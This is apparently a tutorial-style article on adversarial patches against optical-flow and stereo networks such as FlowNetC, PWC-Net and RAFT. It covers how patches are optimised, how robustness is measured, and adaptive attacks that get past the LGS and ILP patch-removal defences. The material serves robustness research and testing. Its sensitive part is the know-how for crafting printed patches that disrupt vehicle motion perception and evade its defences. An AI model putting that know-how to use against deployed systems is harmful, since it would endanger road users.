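# Training motion-estimation networks to resist adversarial patches

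## Motion-estimation networks and adversarial patches

Optical flow is the apparent two-dimensional displacement of each pixel between two frames of a video. Programs that estimate it help to recognise actions, edit footage and steer vehicles, and the leading ones are now neural networks. In 2019 researchers showed that a small printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, can make some of these networks estimate motion wrongly over large parts of the image, far from the patch. Networks that estimate depth from images have a similar problem. One remedy is to retrain the network with a different architecture, with patches in its training images, or against an attack that the trainer keeps recomputing as the network learns (adversarial training).

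### Flow, disparity and endpoint error

Suppose a camera in a moving car records two frames a fraction of a second apart. The corner of a road sign sits at column 400, row 120 in the first frame and at column 412, row 117 in the second. The flow at that pixel is the vector (12, −3), and a flow field holds one such vector $(u, v)$ for every pixel. Before neural networks, programs found the field by optimisation. They assumed that a point keeps its brightness as it moves,

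$$I(x, y, t) \approx I(x+u,\; y+v,\; t+1),$$

and since a great many pixels in the second frame have a suitable brightness, they added a penalty for flow that changes abruptly between neighbours. Horn and Schunck introduced this formulation in 1981. It works well, but solving a fresh optimisation problem for every pair of frames takes time that a car does not have.

Stereo matching is nearly the same task. Two cameras side by side take a picture at the same moment, and the program looks for each pixel of the left image in the right one. Once the images are aligned, a point lies on the same row in both, so the program only has to find the horizontal offset, called the disparity. *PWC-Net* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats disparity as one-dimensional flow. The distance to a point equals the focal length times the spacing of the cameras, divided by the disparity. With a focal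 length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 20 pixels puts an object at 17.5 metres. If the estimate is pushed up to 40 pixels, the object appears to be at 8.75 metres.

The usual score for a flow field is the endpoint error (EPE), the distance in pixels between the predicted vector and the true one, averaged over the image. A network that outputs (9, 1) for the corner of the sign is off by 5 pixels there.

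Many patch experiments use KITTI, a benchmark recorded from a car in traffic, with a laser scanner measuring the true geometry. The 2012 edition has 194 training pairs of static scenes, with true flow for only about half of the pixels because the scanner gets no return from the sky, for example. The 2015 edition adds moving objects and has 200 annotated training pairs. Both editions are far too small to train a large network from scratch, so researchers train mostly on synthetic images and use KITTI for testing and sometimes for final fine-tuning.

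### From an image pair to a flow field

In *FlowNet*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) trained convolutional networks to produce a whole flow field directly from two images. One of their two designs, FlowNetC, is the easiest matching network to follow step by step and the one that adversarial patches disrupt most.

Both frames of the car's video first pass through the same few convolutional layers, separately. These layers replace the pixels with a coarser grid of feature vectors, each of which describes the look of a small area. The size of that area is the receptive field. The correlation layer then compares the two grids. For a location $\mathbf{x}_1$ in the first frame and a candidate location $\mathbf{x}_2$ in the second, the score is the inner product of the two feature vectors,

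$$c(\mathbf{x}_1, \mathbf{x}_2) = \langle \mathbf{f}_1(\mathbf{x}_1),\, \mathbf{f}_2(\mathbf{x}_2) \rangle .$$

Comparing every location with every other would have taken too much computation, so FlowNetC only uses offsets of up to 20 grid cells in each direction, in steps of two. That gives 21 × 21 = 441 scores for each location. For the corner of the sign, the score should be highest near the offset that matches its real motion. The correlation layer only multiplies and adds, with no weights to learn, so interpreting the pattern of scores is left to the layers that follow.

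Those layers shrink the grid further, which lets them combine evidence from large areas. A decoder then doubles the resolution four times, mixing in finer features from earlier layers, to produce a flow field at a quarter of the input's resolution. Plain interpolation enlarges this to full resolution. The other 2015 design, FlowNetS, stacks the two frames into a single input and has no correlation layer. This difference later helped researchers find out what patches exploit.

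PWC-Net first estimates flow on a very coarse feature grid. It uses this estimate to shift ("warp") the second frame's features towards the first, so it only has to search within 4 grid cells of each location for the remaining motion. It repeats this at finer and finer levels. RAFT, introduced three years later (Teed and Deng, 2020), compares all pairs of locations at one-eighth resolution and stores the similarity scores in one large table, the cost volume. It starts from zero flow everywhere, looks up the scores around its current estimate, computes a correction, and repeats.

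In all of these designs, the estimated flow at each pixel depends on a wide surrounding area. This is mostly a strength, because the motion of a blank stretch of road can't be determined without using its surroundings. But it also means that a disturbance in the correlation scores in one place can affect the flow elsewhere in the image.

### Faint perturbations and visible patches

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network err. In the most common form, the attacker may change every pixel of an image, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so the change is too faint to see.

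Finding such an alteration takes the same machinery as training. Training computes how the error changes with the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the error changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, in which every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error:

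$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does much the same, but after each step it moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the edge. The two are nearly interchangeable for motion estimation.

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, used I-FGSM to compute faint perturbations ($\varepsilon = 0.02$, about five of the 255 brightness levels) that made flow networks output whatever flow field they chose, including the motion from an unrelated scene and a field in the shape of the number 42. But each perturbation was fitted to one particular pair of images. When they looked for a single perturbation that would work on any pair, small values of $\varepsilon$ did no severe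 damage. An attacker therefore needs access to the camera's output before the network receives it, and anyone with that much access to a car's computer probably has simpler ways to attack it.

A patch changes the terms. The attacker may alter only a small region, but within it may do anything at all. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the idea for image classifiers. They wrote $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the image that results from applying a transformation $t$ (a rotation or change of size) to patch $p$ and pasting it onto image $x$ at location $l$, and then searched for the patch that does best on average over all three:

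$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the attacker wants the network to report. The average is the important part. Because the patch has to work on many images, in many places and at many angles, it cannot rely on the details of any one scene. Such a patch is *universal*: the attacker makes it once, prints it, and needs no knowledge of where it will end up. In their demonstration a classifier gave a photograph of a banana on a table the label "banana" with 97% confidence, and with the sticker lying on the table it reported "toaster" with 99%.

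Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, and one common approach is to make the patch using other networks and hope it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tried both. For the black-box attack, they made a patch using four classifiers and tested it on a fifth.

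The gradient methods also work for patches, except that they change only the patch's own pixels. For example, *DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch for the wrist camera of a robot arm. The method starts with a plain grey square of 32 × 32 pixels and runs 500 steps of PGD, drawing scenes from a pool of 696 camera frames to make the patch universal. The projection after each step mainly clips the colours to valid values, because the patch doesn't need to be faint.

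Brown and colleagues expected networks that label separate parts of an image, such as object detectors, to mistake the toaster patch for a toaster but get the rest of the image right. For optical flow, the corresponding guess would be that the network estimates the flow incorrectly in one region and correctly elsewhere.

### The first patch attack on optical flow

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) adapted the patch attack to optical flow and found that this guess is badly wrong for some networks. Most later work on the subject reuses or modifies their method.

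A flow network has no target class to aim for, so the attack needs another objective. Ranjan and colleagues chose to reverse the direction of the flow. Let $(u, v)$ be the network's output on a clean pair of frames and $(\tilde{u}, \tilde{v})$ its output on the same pair with the patch in both. They searched for the patch that minimises the cosine of the angle between the two,

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(u,v)\cdot(\tilde{u},\tilde{v})}{\|(u,v)\|\;\|(\tilde{u},\tilde{v})\|}\right].$$

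The cosine is 1 where the patch leaves the direction of motion unchanged and −1 where the patch reverses it. The expectation is over frame pairs, random locations in the image, and changes in size of up to 5% and in rotation of up to 10 degrees, in either direction.

In this formula, Ranjan and colleagues used the network's own clean prediction ("pseudo ground truth") instead of the true flow, because real scenes with complete true flow hardly exist. An attacker can therefore use any unlabelled video, such as the roughly 32,000 raw KITTI frames available to Ranjan and colleagues, compared with 200 in the annotated set. A small drawback is that where the clean prediction is already wrong, the attack pushes the network away from a wrong answer, which may not increase the error. The cosine also ignores length, so a patch that made every vector ten times too long without turning it would count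 as a failure. The resulting patches are strong, but the method does not guarantee that they are the worst possible ones for endpoint error.

The patch had the same location, size and rotation in both frames during optimisation. It was stationary relative to the camera, like a sticker on the windscreen, so the correct flow over it was zero.

For the white-box tests, they made circular patches in four sizes for each of five networks, none of which had been tuned on KITTI. FlowNet2 is a large stack of FlowNetC and FlowNetS networks. SpyNet and Back2Future, like PWC-Net, work from coarse to fine, and Back2Future was trained without labelled flow. They then resized each image in the KITTI 2015 training set to 384 × 1280 pixels and placed the patch at a random location. The average endpoint errors, in pixels, were as follows.

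| Network | No patch | 25-pixel patch (0.1% of image) | 51-pixel (0.5%) | 102-pixel (2.1%) | 153-pixel (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

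A patch that covers a thousandth of the image doubles FlowNetC's error, and the largest patch multiplies it by more than six. PWC-Net's error rises from 11.03 to 12.52 under an attack made specifically for it. Schrodi and colleagues later discovered that the 2019 tests used wrongly normalised images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2, which made the absolute errors for both networks too high. FlowNetC remained vulnerable after the correction.

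The damage also looks different in the two groups. In one example from Ranjan and colleagues, a patch covering about half a per cent of the image disturbs FlowNetC's flow over roughly half of the picture, and in some scenes the motion of whole objects disappears. In PWC-Net and Back2Future, the errors stay within the area of the patch. However, a network that resists patches is not necessarily accurate. The patches hardly affect SpyNet, yet its error on clean images is well above PWC-Net's error under the strongest attack.

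### One patch for several networks, on screen and on paper

An attacker will rarely know which network a car runs, so Ranjan and colleagues optimised another patch jointly against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net and tested it on all five networks and two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow. To make the test more realistic, they used KITTI's records of camera motion and depth to move the patch between the two frames as if it were attached to something fixed in the scene.

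| Method | No patch | Joint patch |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 (used to make the patch) | 11.90 | 36.13 |
| PWC-Net (used to make the patch) | 11.03 | 11.01 |
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 86.12 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.39 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 17.44 |
| EpicFlow | 4.52 | 4.66 |
| LDOF | 9.20 | 9.17 |

The patch caused the largest error in FlowNetC, which was not used to create it. This is a weaker black-box result than it sounds, because FlowNet2, which was used, contains a FlowNetC component that the attack may have learned to break. PWC-Net was also used to create the patch but was unharmed by it. FlowNetC's error was 77.78 when the patch was stationary relative to the camera and somewhat higher when it moved, so movement did not protect the network. The error does not come mainly from the pixels under the patch, since it is still 80.69 for the moving patch when those pixels are excluded.

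Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the classical methods are robust to these attacks, and the table supports this for the patch they used. But they tested LDOF and EpicFlow only with a patch optimised against other methods, which is a much easier test than the white-box one FlowNetC failed. The difference between these tests matters much more for retrained networks.

Finally, they printed the joint patch at 1200 dots per inch and eight times its size in the image, placed it in a real scene and filmed it. FlowNetC's output broke down whether or not the camera moved, while FlowNet2's broke down more readily when it moved. The effect on FlowNetC vanished when a person stepped in front of the patch. The evidence is limited to pictures and a video, because endpoint error can't be computed without the true flow for the filmed scene. It shows that a printed patch can work, but not how often.

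These results are for the networks of 2019, and newer ones are more accurate. *WAFT* (Wang and Deng, 2025) compares methods by the share of KITTI pixels whose estimated flow is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5% of the true length. That share is 10.41% for FlowNet2, 7.72% for an improved PWC-Net, 5.10% for RAFT, and 3.31% for the WAFT network. WAFT has no correlation layer, which until recently seemed necessary for this level of accuracy. An engineer choosing a flow network today would not choose FlowNetC, and its collapse is by itself weak evidence about current systems.

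Researchers have nonetheless continued to attack flow networks. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) used the same cosine objective to make patches for RAFT and two of its successors, and *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the printed pattern with infrared lamps. FlowNetC remained a useful test case for defenses because patches harm it so badly.

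A patch cannot change once it is on the wall, but the network's owner can retrain the network, if necessary on images that contain that patch. The attacker can then make a new patch against the retrained network. The questions are whether training can remove the weakness and, if so, whether it protects only against the attacks used in training or also against those designed later.

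## What counts as robustness to a patch

Suppose an engineer retrains a flow network, and a patch now raises its endpoint error by one pixel instead of forty. Whether this shows that the network is robust depends on how the engineer measured the error, where they placed the patch and, above all, how they chose it. Published tests differ on all three, and some of the differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion.

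### Three ways to measure the damage

Let $f_i$ be the flow vector that the network outputs at pixel $i$ for a clean pair of frames, $\tilde f_i$ its output at the same pixel when the patch is present, and $f^*_i$ the true flow. $\Omega$ is the set of all pixels and $P$ the set of pixels under the patch.

The *error under attack* is the ordinary endpoint error, computed on attacked images:

$$E = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\|\tilde f_i - f^*_i\|.$$

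Ranjan and colleagues and Schrodi and colleagues both report this figure next to the error on clean images. The *output change* compares the network with itself and needs no ground truth, so a tester can compute it on any video:

$$C = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\|\tilde f_i - f_i\|.$$

The *outside-patch change* is the same thing without the pixels under the patch. Scheurer and colleagues use it to find out how far the damage spreads:

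$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\Omega\setminus P|}\sum_{i\in\Omega\setminus P}\|\tilde f_i - f_i\|.$$

The corner of the road sign from the previous section shows that a patch can change the network's output without increasing its error. The true flow at the corner was (12, −3), and the network's output of (9, 1) was off by 5 pixels. Suppose a patch elsewhere in the image moves the output to (15, −7). The output has changed by 10 pixels, but it is still off by 5, now in the opposite direction. If the patch instead moved the output to (12, −3), the output would change by 5 pixels and the error would drop to zero.

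The two quantities are linked by the triangle inequality,

$$\|\tilde f_i - f^*_i\| \le \|\tilde f_i - f_i\| + \|f_i - f^*_i\|,$$

which means that a patch cannot raise the average error by more than the average output change over the same pixels. A small output change therefore proves that this patch did little harm on these images. A large one doesn't prove that it did much.

A network whose output changes little when its input is perturbed can still be inaccurate. A network that outputs the same flow field for every input would get a perfect score of zero, because its output never changes. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) make this point in *RobustSpring* and argue that testers should report accuracy and stability separately.

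The rise in error has a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) damaged KITTI images in 20 ways, such as blur, fog and noise. The average error of Farnebäck's method, a classical algorithm from 2003, rose from 25.60 to 28.00 pixels. RAFT's rose from 4.29 to 9.54, an increase more than twice as large, and about thirteen times as large relative to clean error. Yet RAFT was far more accurate on damaged images than Farnebäck's method was on clean ones.

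Retraining can produce the same illusion. If it makes a network less accurate in general, the clean error rises, and the gap between the clean and attacked errors can shrink without any improvement in the attacked error. A tester should report both errors, not just their difference or ratio.

Averages also hide where an error is. The KITTI frames in these experiments measure 1280 × 384 pixels, or 491,520 in all. A square of 102 × 102 pixels covers 10,404 of them, about 2.1%. Suppose the network's output was correct inside the square, a patch there makes it wrong by 40 pixels throughout the square, and nothing changes elsewhere. The average endpoint error rises by

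$$40 \times \frac{10{,}404}{491{,}520} \approx 0.85 \text{ pixels},$$

and the outside-patch change is zero. (The patches are in fact circles, which would bring the figure down to about two thirds of a pixel. And since KITTI has true flow for only some pixels, the exact weight of the patch area depends on how many of those it covers.) Another patch might make the flow wrong by 0.85 pixels everywhere in the image. The average error would be the same, but the outside-patch change would be 0.85.

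For a car, the first failure could look like an object moving quickly across the road, while the second might hardly matter. The outside-patch change is suitable for testing whether a poster on a wall can disturb the flow on the other side of the picture, but not for testing what the network outputs at the poster itself.

### Where the patch is, and what the true flow there should be

Ranjan and colleagues put the patch at one random location in each image. Schrodi and colleagues moved it across the image in steps of 25 pixels, which gives almost 600 positions for a 102-pixel patch. They computed the error at each position to find the best, median and worst locations for every image. In their tests, FlowNetC has an error of 11.50 without a patch, 25.95 with a 102-pixel patch at a random location, and 52.66 with that patch at the worst location.

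Both figures are useful. The random-location figure estimates the average harm from a patch whose maker can't control where it appears in the camera's view. The worst-location figure estimates the harm if an attacker could pick the most damaging spot in every frame, which Schrodi and colleagues consider hard to do in the physical world. Still, a car driving past a poster sees it at many positions in successive frames, so the poster may appear in some damaging spots without any effort from the attacker.

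The worst-location figure needs a control, because a patch always hides part of the scene and the highest of 600 errors will usually exceed the clean error whatever the pattern. One variant of FlowNetC that Schrodi and colleagues built had a clean error of 18.81. An optimised patch at the worst location raised it to 23.4, and a patch of random noise raised it to 23.32, so almost none of the increase came from the optimisation. Without the noise patch, a reader might have taken the increase for a successful attack.

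The patch's motion also affects the measured error. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced a patch that was stationary relative to the camera with one fixed in the scene, the worst-location error of a redesigned FlowNetC rose from 12.16 to 13.60 for the 102-pixel patch and from 12.11 to 14.57 for the 153-pixel one. The error rose because the search had found positions at the border of the first frame where the patch had left the picture by the second frame, so the network could not match it between frames, whatever its pattern.

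It's also not obvious what the correct flow at the patch is. Scheurer and colleagues describe two views. If the patch is a real object in the scene, the true flow is the object's own motion, which is zero for a sticker on the windscreen. If the patch is a disturbance to be ignored, the true flow is that of the road behind it. Suppose the road moves by 30 pixels and the network outputs zero across a 102-pixel square. That output is correct on the first view, but on the second it adds about 0.64 pixels to the average error for the whole image. Scheurer and colleagues leave the patch area out of their robustness score to avoid choosing between the two views.

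Schrodi and colleagues set the true flow under a stationary patch to zero, so an attack can lower the error. In their tests, RAFT's error is 5.86 without a patch. With a black and white striped patch at the median location, it falls to 5.49 for the 102-pixel size and 5.17 for the 153-pixel size. This is probably because the patch covers pixels whose motion is hard to estimate and replaces them with a stationary disc, whose motion RAFT estimates correctly.

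A retrained network could benefit from the same effect. If all the patches in its training data were stationary, it might learn to output zero flow wherever a patch appears. Such a network would score well on a test with stationary patches, but its error would show up if the patches moved.

### An error in the 2019 measurements

Two results sometimes differ for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as the wrong normalisation in the 2019 tests of FlowNetC and FlowNet2. The training code for these networks scaled pixel values to the range 0 to 1 and then subtracted the average of each colour channel, whereas the tests scaled them to the range −1 to 1. Schrodi and colleagues optimised and tested patches under both schemes and found the following endpoint errors at the worst location.

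| Network and scaling | No patch | 102-pixel patch | 153-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, as in 2019 | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, corrected | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2, as in 2019 | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, corrected | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

The correction reduces FlowNetC's error by almost half for the smaller patch and by nearly three quarters for the larger one. It also changes the conclusion about FlowNet2, which in 2019 appeared to be highly vulnerable to patches, like FlowNetC. With the right scaling, the largest optimised patch adds 3.29 pixels to FlowNet2's error at the worst location, down from more than 31.

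An error like this could easily be mistaken for the effect of a defence. Someone who retrained FlowNetC, tested it with correctly scaled images and compared the result with the 2019 figures would credit the training with an improvement of tens of pixels that came from the scaling. The safest comparison is between the original and retrained networks, using the same code, images and patch search.

The clean errors show that figures from separate papers are hard to compare. RAFT's clean error on the KITTI training images is 5.86 in Schrodi and colleagues' tests and 0.63 in Scheurer and colleagues' tests. Schrodi and colleagues used weights that had not been tuned on KITTI. Scheurer and colleagues presumably used weights that had been, perhaps on the same images they tested.

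### How new is the test attack?

A retrained network usually resists the patches it was trained on, and if it doesn't, the training has failed. Other test attacks can differ slightly or greatly from those used in training, and the labels below distinguish them.

| Label | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known patch on new images | The scenes | A patch from the training data, pasted onto road scenes that were not in it |
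| New position, size or motion | How the patch appears in the image | The same patch, but larger than in training or moving between frames |
| Re-optimised patch | The pattern, made against the retrained network | A fresh run of the original attack on the new weights |
| New pattern family | The type of pattern | Stripes, after training on optimised colour patterns |
| Another kind of perturbation | How the attacker alters the image | Faint changes to every pixel, or artificial snow |

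In the first two rows, the attacker doesn't react to the retraining. A known patch was fitted to the network as it was before retraining, so resisting it is weak evidence of robustness. The patch may fail because the network has changed, just as a patch made for one network often fails on another. Even retraining without patches might weaken it somewhat, because the weights would come out different. To find out how much the patches in the training data contributed, a tester would have to compare the network with one retrained in the same way without them.

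A re-optimised patch is the first test in which the attacker responds, but it isn't necessarily the hardest, because optimisation can miss patterns that work better than the ones it finds. The best optimised 102-pixel patch that Schrodi and colleagues report for FlowNet2 raises its error to 12.40 at the worst location, while their hand-drawn striped patch of the same size raises it to 21.63. An optimised attack therefore gives a lower bound on how vulnerable a network is. The true worst case could be much higher, and trying a few patterns from a different family is an easy way to look for it.

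Researchers often call a test attack "unseen", which can refer to any row of the table. For example, Schrodi and colleagues trained networks on faint perturbations from I-FGSM and tested them on perturbations from an "unseen" attack, MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM is stronger, but it uses the same kind of gradient step with added momentum, so in the table it is closer to a re-optimised attack than to another kind of perturbation.

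### Attacks made with knowledge of the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The clearest demonstration for optical flow involves two defences that try to remove the patch from the image before the network receives it, without retraining the network. Earlier work had tested them in a system that recognises actions in videos, using patches designed without considering the defence. Scheurer and colleagues tested the defences on optical flow itself, with patches designed to get around them.

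The defences are called Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP). Both rely on the fact that adversarial patches tend to be full of sharp colour changes. They first compute the local contrast $G_i$ at each pixel, LGS from first derivatives of the image and ILP from second derivatives, and rescale it so that it runs from 0 to 1 within each image:

$$\bar G_i = \frac{G_i - \min_j G_j}{\max_j G_j - \min_j G_j}.$$

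They then divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and mark every pixel in any block whose total contrast exceeds a threshold. LGS darkens the marked pixels by multiplying their brightness by $1 - \min(1,\, 15\,\bar G_i)$, so a marked pixel turns black if its rescaled contrast $\bar G_i$ is at least 1/15. ILP rechecks the marked pixels individually, then fills them in with colours from their surroundings.

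An attacker who wants to optimise a patch through these steps has a problem. A threshold is flat almost everywhere, so a small change to a pixel usually changes nothing in the output, and the gradient is zero. The same is true wherever LGS has already turned a pixel black. Scheurer and colleagues ran the defences normally in the forward direction, but when they computed gradients they treated the thresholds as if they simply passed their input through. They also added a penalty for contrast inside the patch $P$ to the cosine objective of the 2019 attack:

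$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \alpha\,\|\nabla P\|, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-8}.$$

The version for ILP uses second derivatives here too. The penalty favours smooth patches that the defence doesn't detect. For FlowNetC, the change outside the patch, in pixels, was as follows.

| Defence | Ordinary patch | Patch made against LGS | Patch made against ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.74 | 50.46 | 56.56 |
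| LGS | 3.75 | 23.36 | 10.99 |
| ILP | 4.66 | 23.04 | 55.26 |

Both defences greatly reduce the effect of the ordinary patch (first column), LGS by 95%, but they work much less well against patches made to defeat them. A patch made against LGS brings the effect back up to 23.36, and one made against ILP raises it from 4.66 to 55.26. The ILP patch has almost the same effect on FlowNetC without any defence (56.56), so ILP hardly weakens it. LGS still helps somewhat against its own adaptive attack, but an engineer would do much better to replace FlowNetC. Without any defence, the ordinary patch changes the output of the other six networks in the study by at most 2.17 pixels.

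The adaptive attack's success depended heavily on the optimiser and its settings. Scheurer and colleagues tried two optimisers with several step sizes and two ways of keeping colours valid. With stochastic gradient descent, the optimiser used for the 2019 patches, none of the four settings tried against LGS on FlowNetC produced a change of more than 3.98 pixels, about the same as the ordinary patch. I-FGSM with a small step size reached 22.64 pixels. A tester who had tried only stochastic gradient descent would have reported that LGS withstands adaptive attacks. The effect of the ordinary attack on undefended FlowNetC varies even more, from 8.22 to 76.28 pixels depending on the settings.

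The defences harmed the other six networks, which included the redesigned FlowNetC (Robust FlowNetC) and two successors of RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer. The table gives the results for ILP, in pixels. The undefended networks were attacked with the ordinary patch, and the defended ones with the patch made against ILP.

| Network | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, ILP | Outside-patch change, no defence | Outside-patch change, ILP | Error under attack, no defence | Error under attack, ILP |
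|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 12.77 | 1.78 | 3.25 | 12.64 | 12.31 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 24.74 | 1.48 | 3.36 | 25.11 | 25.29 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.52 | 2.17 | 4.25 | 15.27 | 15.65 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 1.49 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

ILP and LGS both raise the clean error and the outside-patch change for every network here. The clean error rises because ordinary road scenes also contain sharp contrasts. The defences black out or paint over parts of these scenes, removing details that the network needs for matching.

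The outside-patch change is harder to explain, because the strongest patches against the defended RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer were noisy patterns that the defences detect easily. Such patterns may work because of the rescaling formula. A patch with extreme contrast raises the maximum in the denominator, so the rescaled contrast everywhere else falls and the defence stops erasing the rest of the scene. The flow then changes over a large area because it improves. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed that the defence was responsible by testing a simple checkerboard, which changed RAFT's output by 0.19 pixels without a defence, 1.45 with LGS and 1.53 with ILP.

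This is why the last two columns of the table conflict with the middle two. When error is measured against ground truth, four of the six networks have a lower error under attack with ILP than without it. It isn't clear whether these errors include the patch area, which could account for part of such small differences. A reader who looked only at the error under attack might conclude that ILP protects RAFT.

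That would be a mistake, because these patches were designed to change the output, not to raise the error. An attacker who wanted the defended RAFT to make large errors would do better without the patch, since its error is 1.36 on clean images and 0.68 with the patch. If the clean image counts as one of the attacker's options, the worst error with either defence is higher than the worst error without it for all six networks, although for Robust FlowNetC with ILP the margin is only 12.77 against 12.64. Scheurer and colleagues' verdict on the defences therefore holds for KITTI under both measures. Results on other data are more mixed, since their supplement reports that ILP made RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer more robust on versions of two synthetic datasets, Sintel and Driving.

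A retrained network has no separate detector to get around, so the basic adaptive attack is simpler. The attacker computes gradients through the new weights and runs the optimisation again. If the re-optimised patch fails, either the network is robust or the optimiser got stuck, and the tester has to find out which. Schrodi and colleagues optimised more than 20 patches per size against their redesigned network, using various learning rates. They kept the three that did the most damage, searched for the worst location for each and reported the highest error. They also tried a different objective and used the striped patch, which involves no gradients and would still have worked if the optimised patches had failed only because the gradients were uninformative.

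Testers should also adapt the attack to what the network may have learned in training. If the network has only seen high-contrast patches, they should try smooth ones, and if it has learned to ignore stationary patches, they should move them. Scheurer and colleagues add that testers should report the defended network's clean error and test the flow network separately when it is part of a larger system. Otherwise, a system that recognises actions may seem protected only because it makes little use of the flow.

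### Corruption benchmarks

More recent benchmarks measure robustness to ordinary image damage, but their scores shouldn't be used as a substitute for patch tests. Oei and colleagues applied 20 corruptions to the test images of Spring, a collection of computer-generated stereo videos. The corruptions include colour changes, blur, noise, compression and weather. Snow and rain move through the scene in three dimensions, so each flake or drop appears in consistent places across successive frames and both cameras. To make the corruptions comparable, they adjusted the strength of each until the damaged images reached a set similarity to the originals.

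Their robustness score is the output change over the whole image. They avoid ground truth partly because it is ambiguous, as it is under a patch. In a snowstorm, the true flow at a pixel could be that of the snowflake or that of the wall behind it. Most of the output change comes from the background rather than from the motion of the flakes and drops. When they left out all pixels that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image, the score changed by at most 5%. For snow, it fell by up to 25%.

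The ranking also depends on the choice of summary statistic. Among nine optical-flow networks, FlowNet2 ranks eighth by its average over the 20 corruptions but third by its median. It is one of the most stable networks under noise, but rain changes its output by 63.71 pixels, which dominates the average.

None of these scores measure robustness to patches. The 20 corruptions don't include a patch, and corruptions such as rain aren't optimised against a particular network. The networks also rank differently in patch tests. SpyNet does better than RAFT on the corruption benchmark, with an average change of 4.29 pixels compared with 5.64, but in the patch tests of Scheurer and colleagues, RAFT's change outside the patch was less than a quarter of SpyNet's. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and probably different weights.

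Oei and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to be slightly more stable under corruptions, whereas earlier work they cite found accurate networks to be less stable under adversarial perturbations. Corruption scores are still worth reporting alongside a patch test because they can show whether training on patches has made a network less reliable in ordinary bad weather.

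## Why patches mislead matching, and retraining a redesigned network

FlowNetC and PWC-Net both have a correlation layer, yet patches ruin FlowNetC's output and barely disturb PWC-Net's. Ranjan and colleagues suspected FlowNetC's encoder-decoder design, which shrinks the images to a very coarse grid and then enlarges the result. Schrodi and colleagues instead proposed that ambiguous matches were the cause, and redesigned FlowNetC to avoid them. The redesigned network resists patches even though its training images contained none.

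### Ambiguous matches and the aperture problem

A correlation layer works well when each piece of the first frame resembles only one piece of the second. The corner of a road sign is easy to match, while a slat in a long fence is not, because every other slat looks the same. Schrodi and colleagues argue that adversarial patches contain repeated patterns, which match in many places. The correlation layer then produces high scores over a wide area. Later layers spread these scores into the surroundings, where they outnumber the correct matches.

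Suppose a patch consists of vertical stripes that repeat every $T$ pixels and stays still between the frames. If the receptive field of a feature lies entirely on the stripes, the feature doesn't change when the field moves up or down, or sideways by a whole number of periods. The correlation score is therefore the same for all of these offsets:

$$c\big(\mathbf{x}_1,\; \mathbf{x}_1 + (kT,\, s)\big) = \|\mathbf{f}_1(\mathbf{x}_1)\|^2 \quad \text{for every whole number } k \text{ and every } s,$$

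as long as the second field also lies on the stripes. In FlowNetC, grid cells are 8 pixels apart and candidate offsets are 16 pixels apart. With stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, the cell at the centre of a round 102-pixel patch has 13 candidate offsets with exactly the same score, and only one of them is correct.

This is closely related to the aperture problem, a classical difficulty in motion estimation. If the brightness of a moving point stays constant and the motion is small, then

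$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0,$$

where $I_x$, $I_y$ and $I_t$ are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, down the image and over time. This is one equation with two unknowns. On vertical stripes $I_y$ is zero, so the equation gives no information about the vertical motion $v$. Someone who watches the stripes through a small hole can't tell whether they are sliding up or down. A larger hole that shows the end of a stripe, or an object next to it, settles the question. Strictly speaking, the aperture problem is only this ambiguity along the stripes, but Schrodi and colleagues use the term for the sideways repetition as well.

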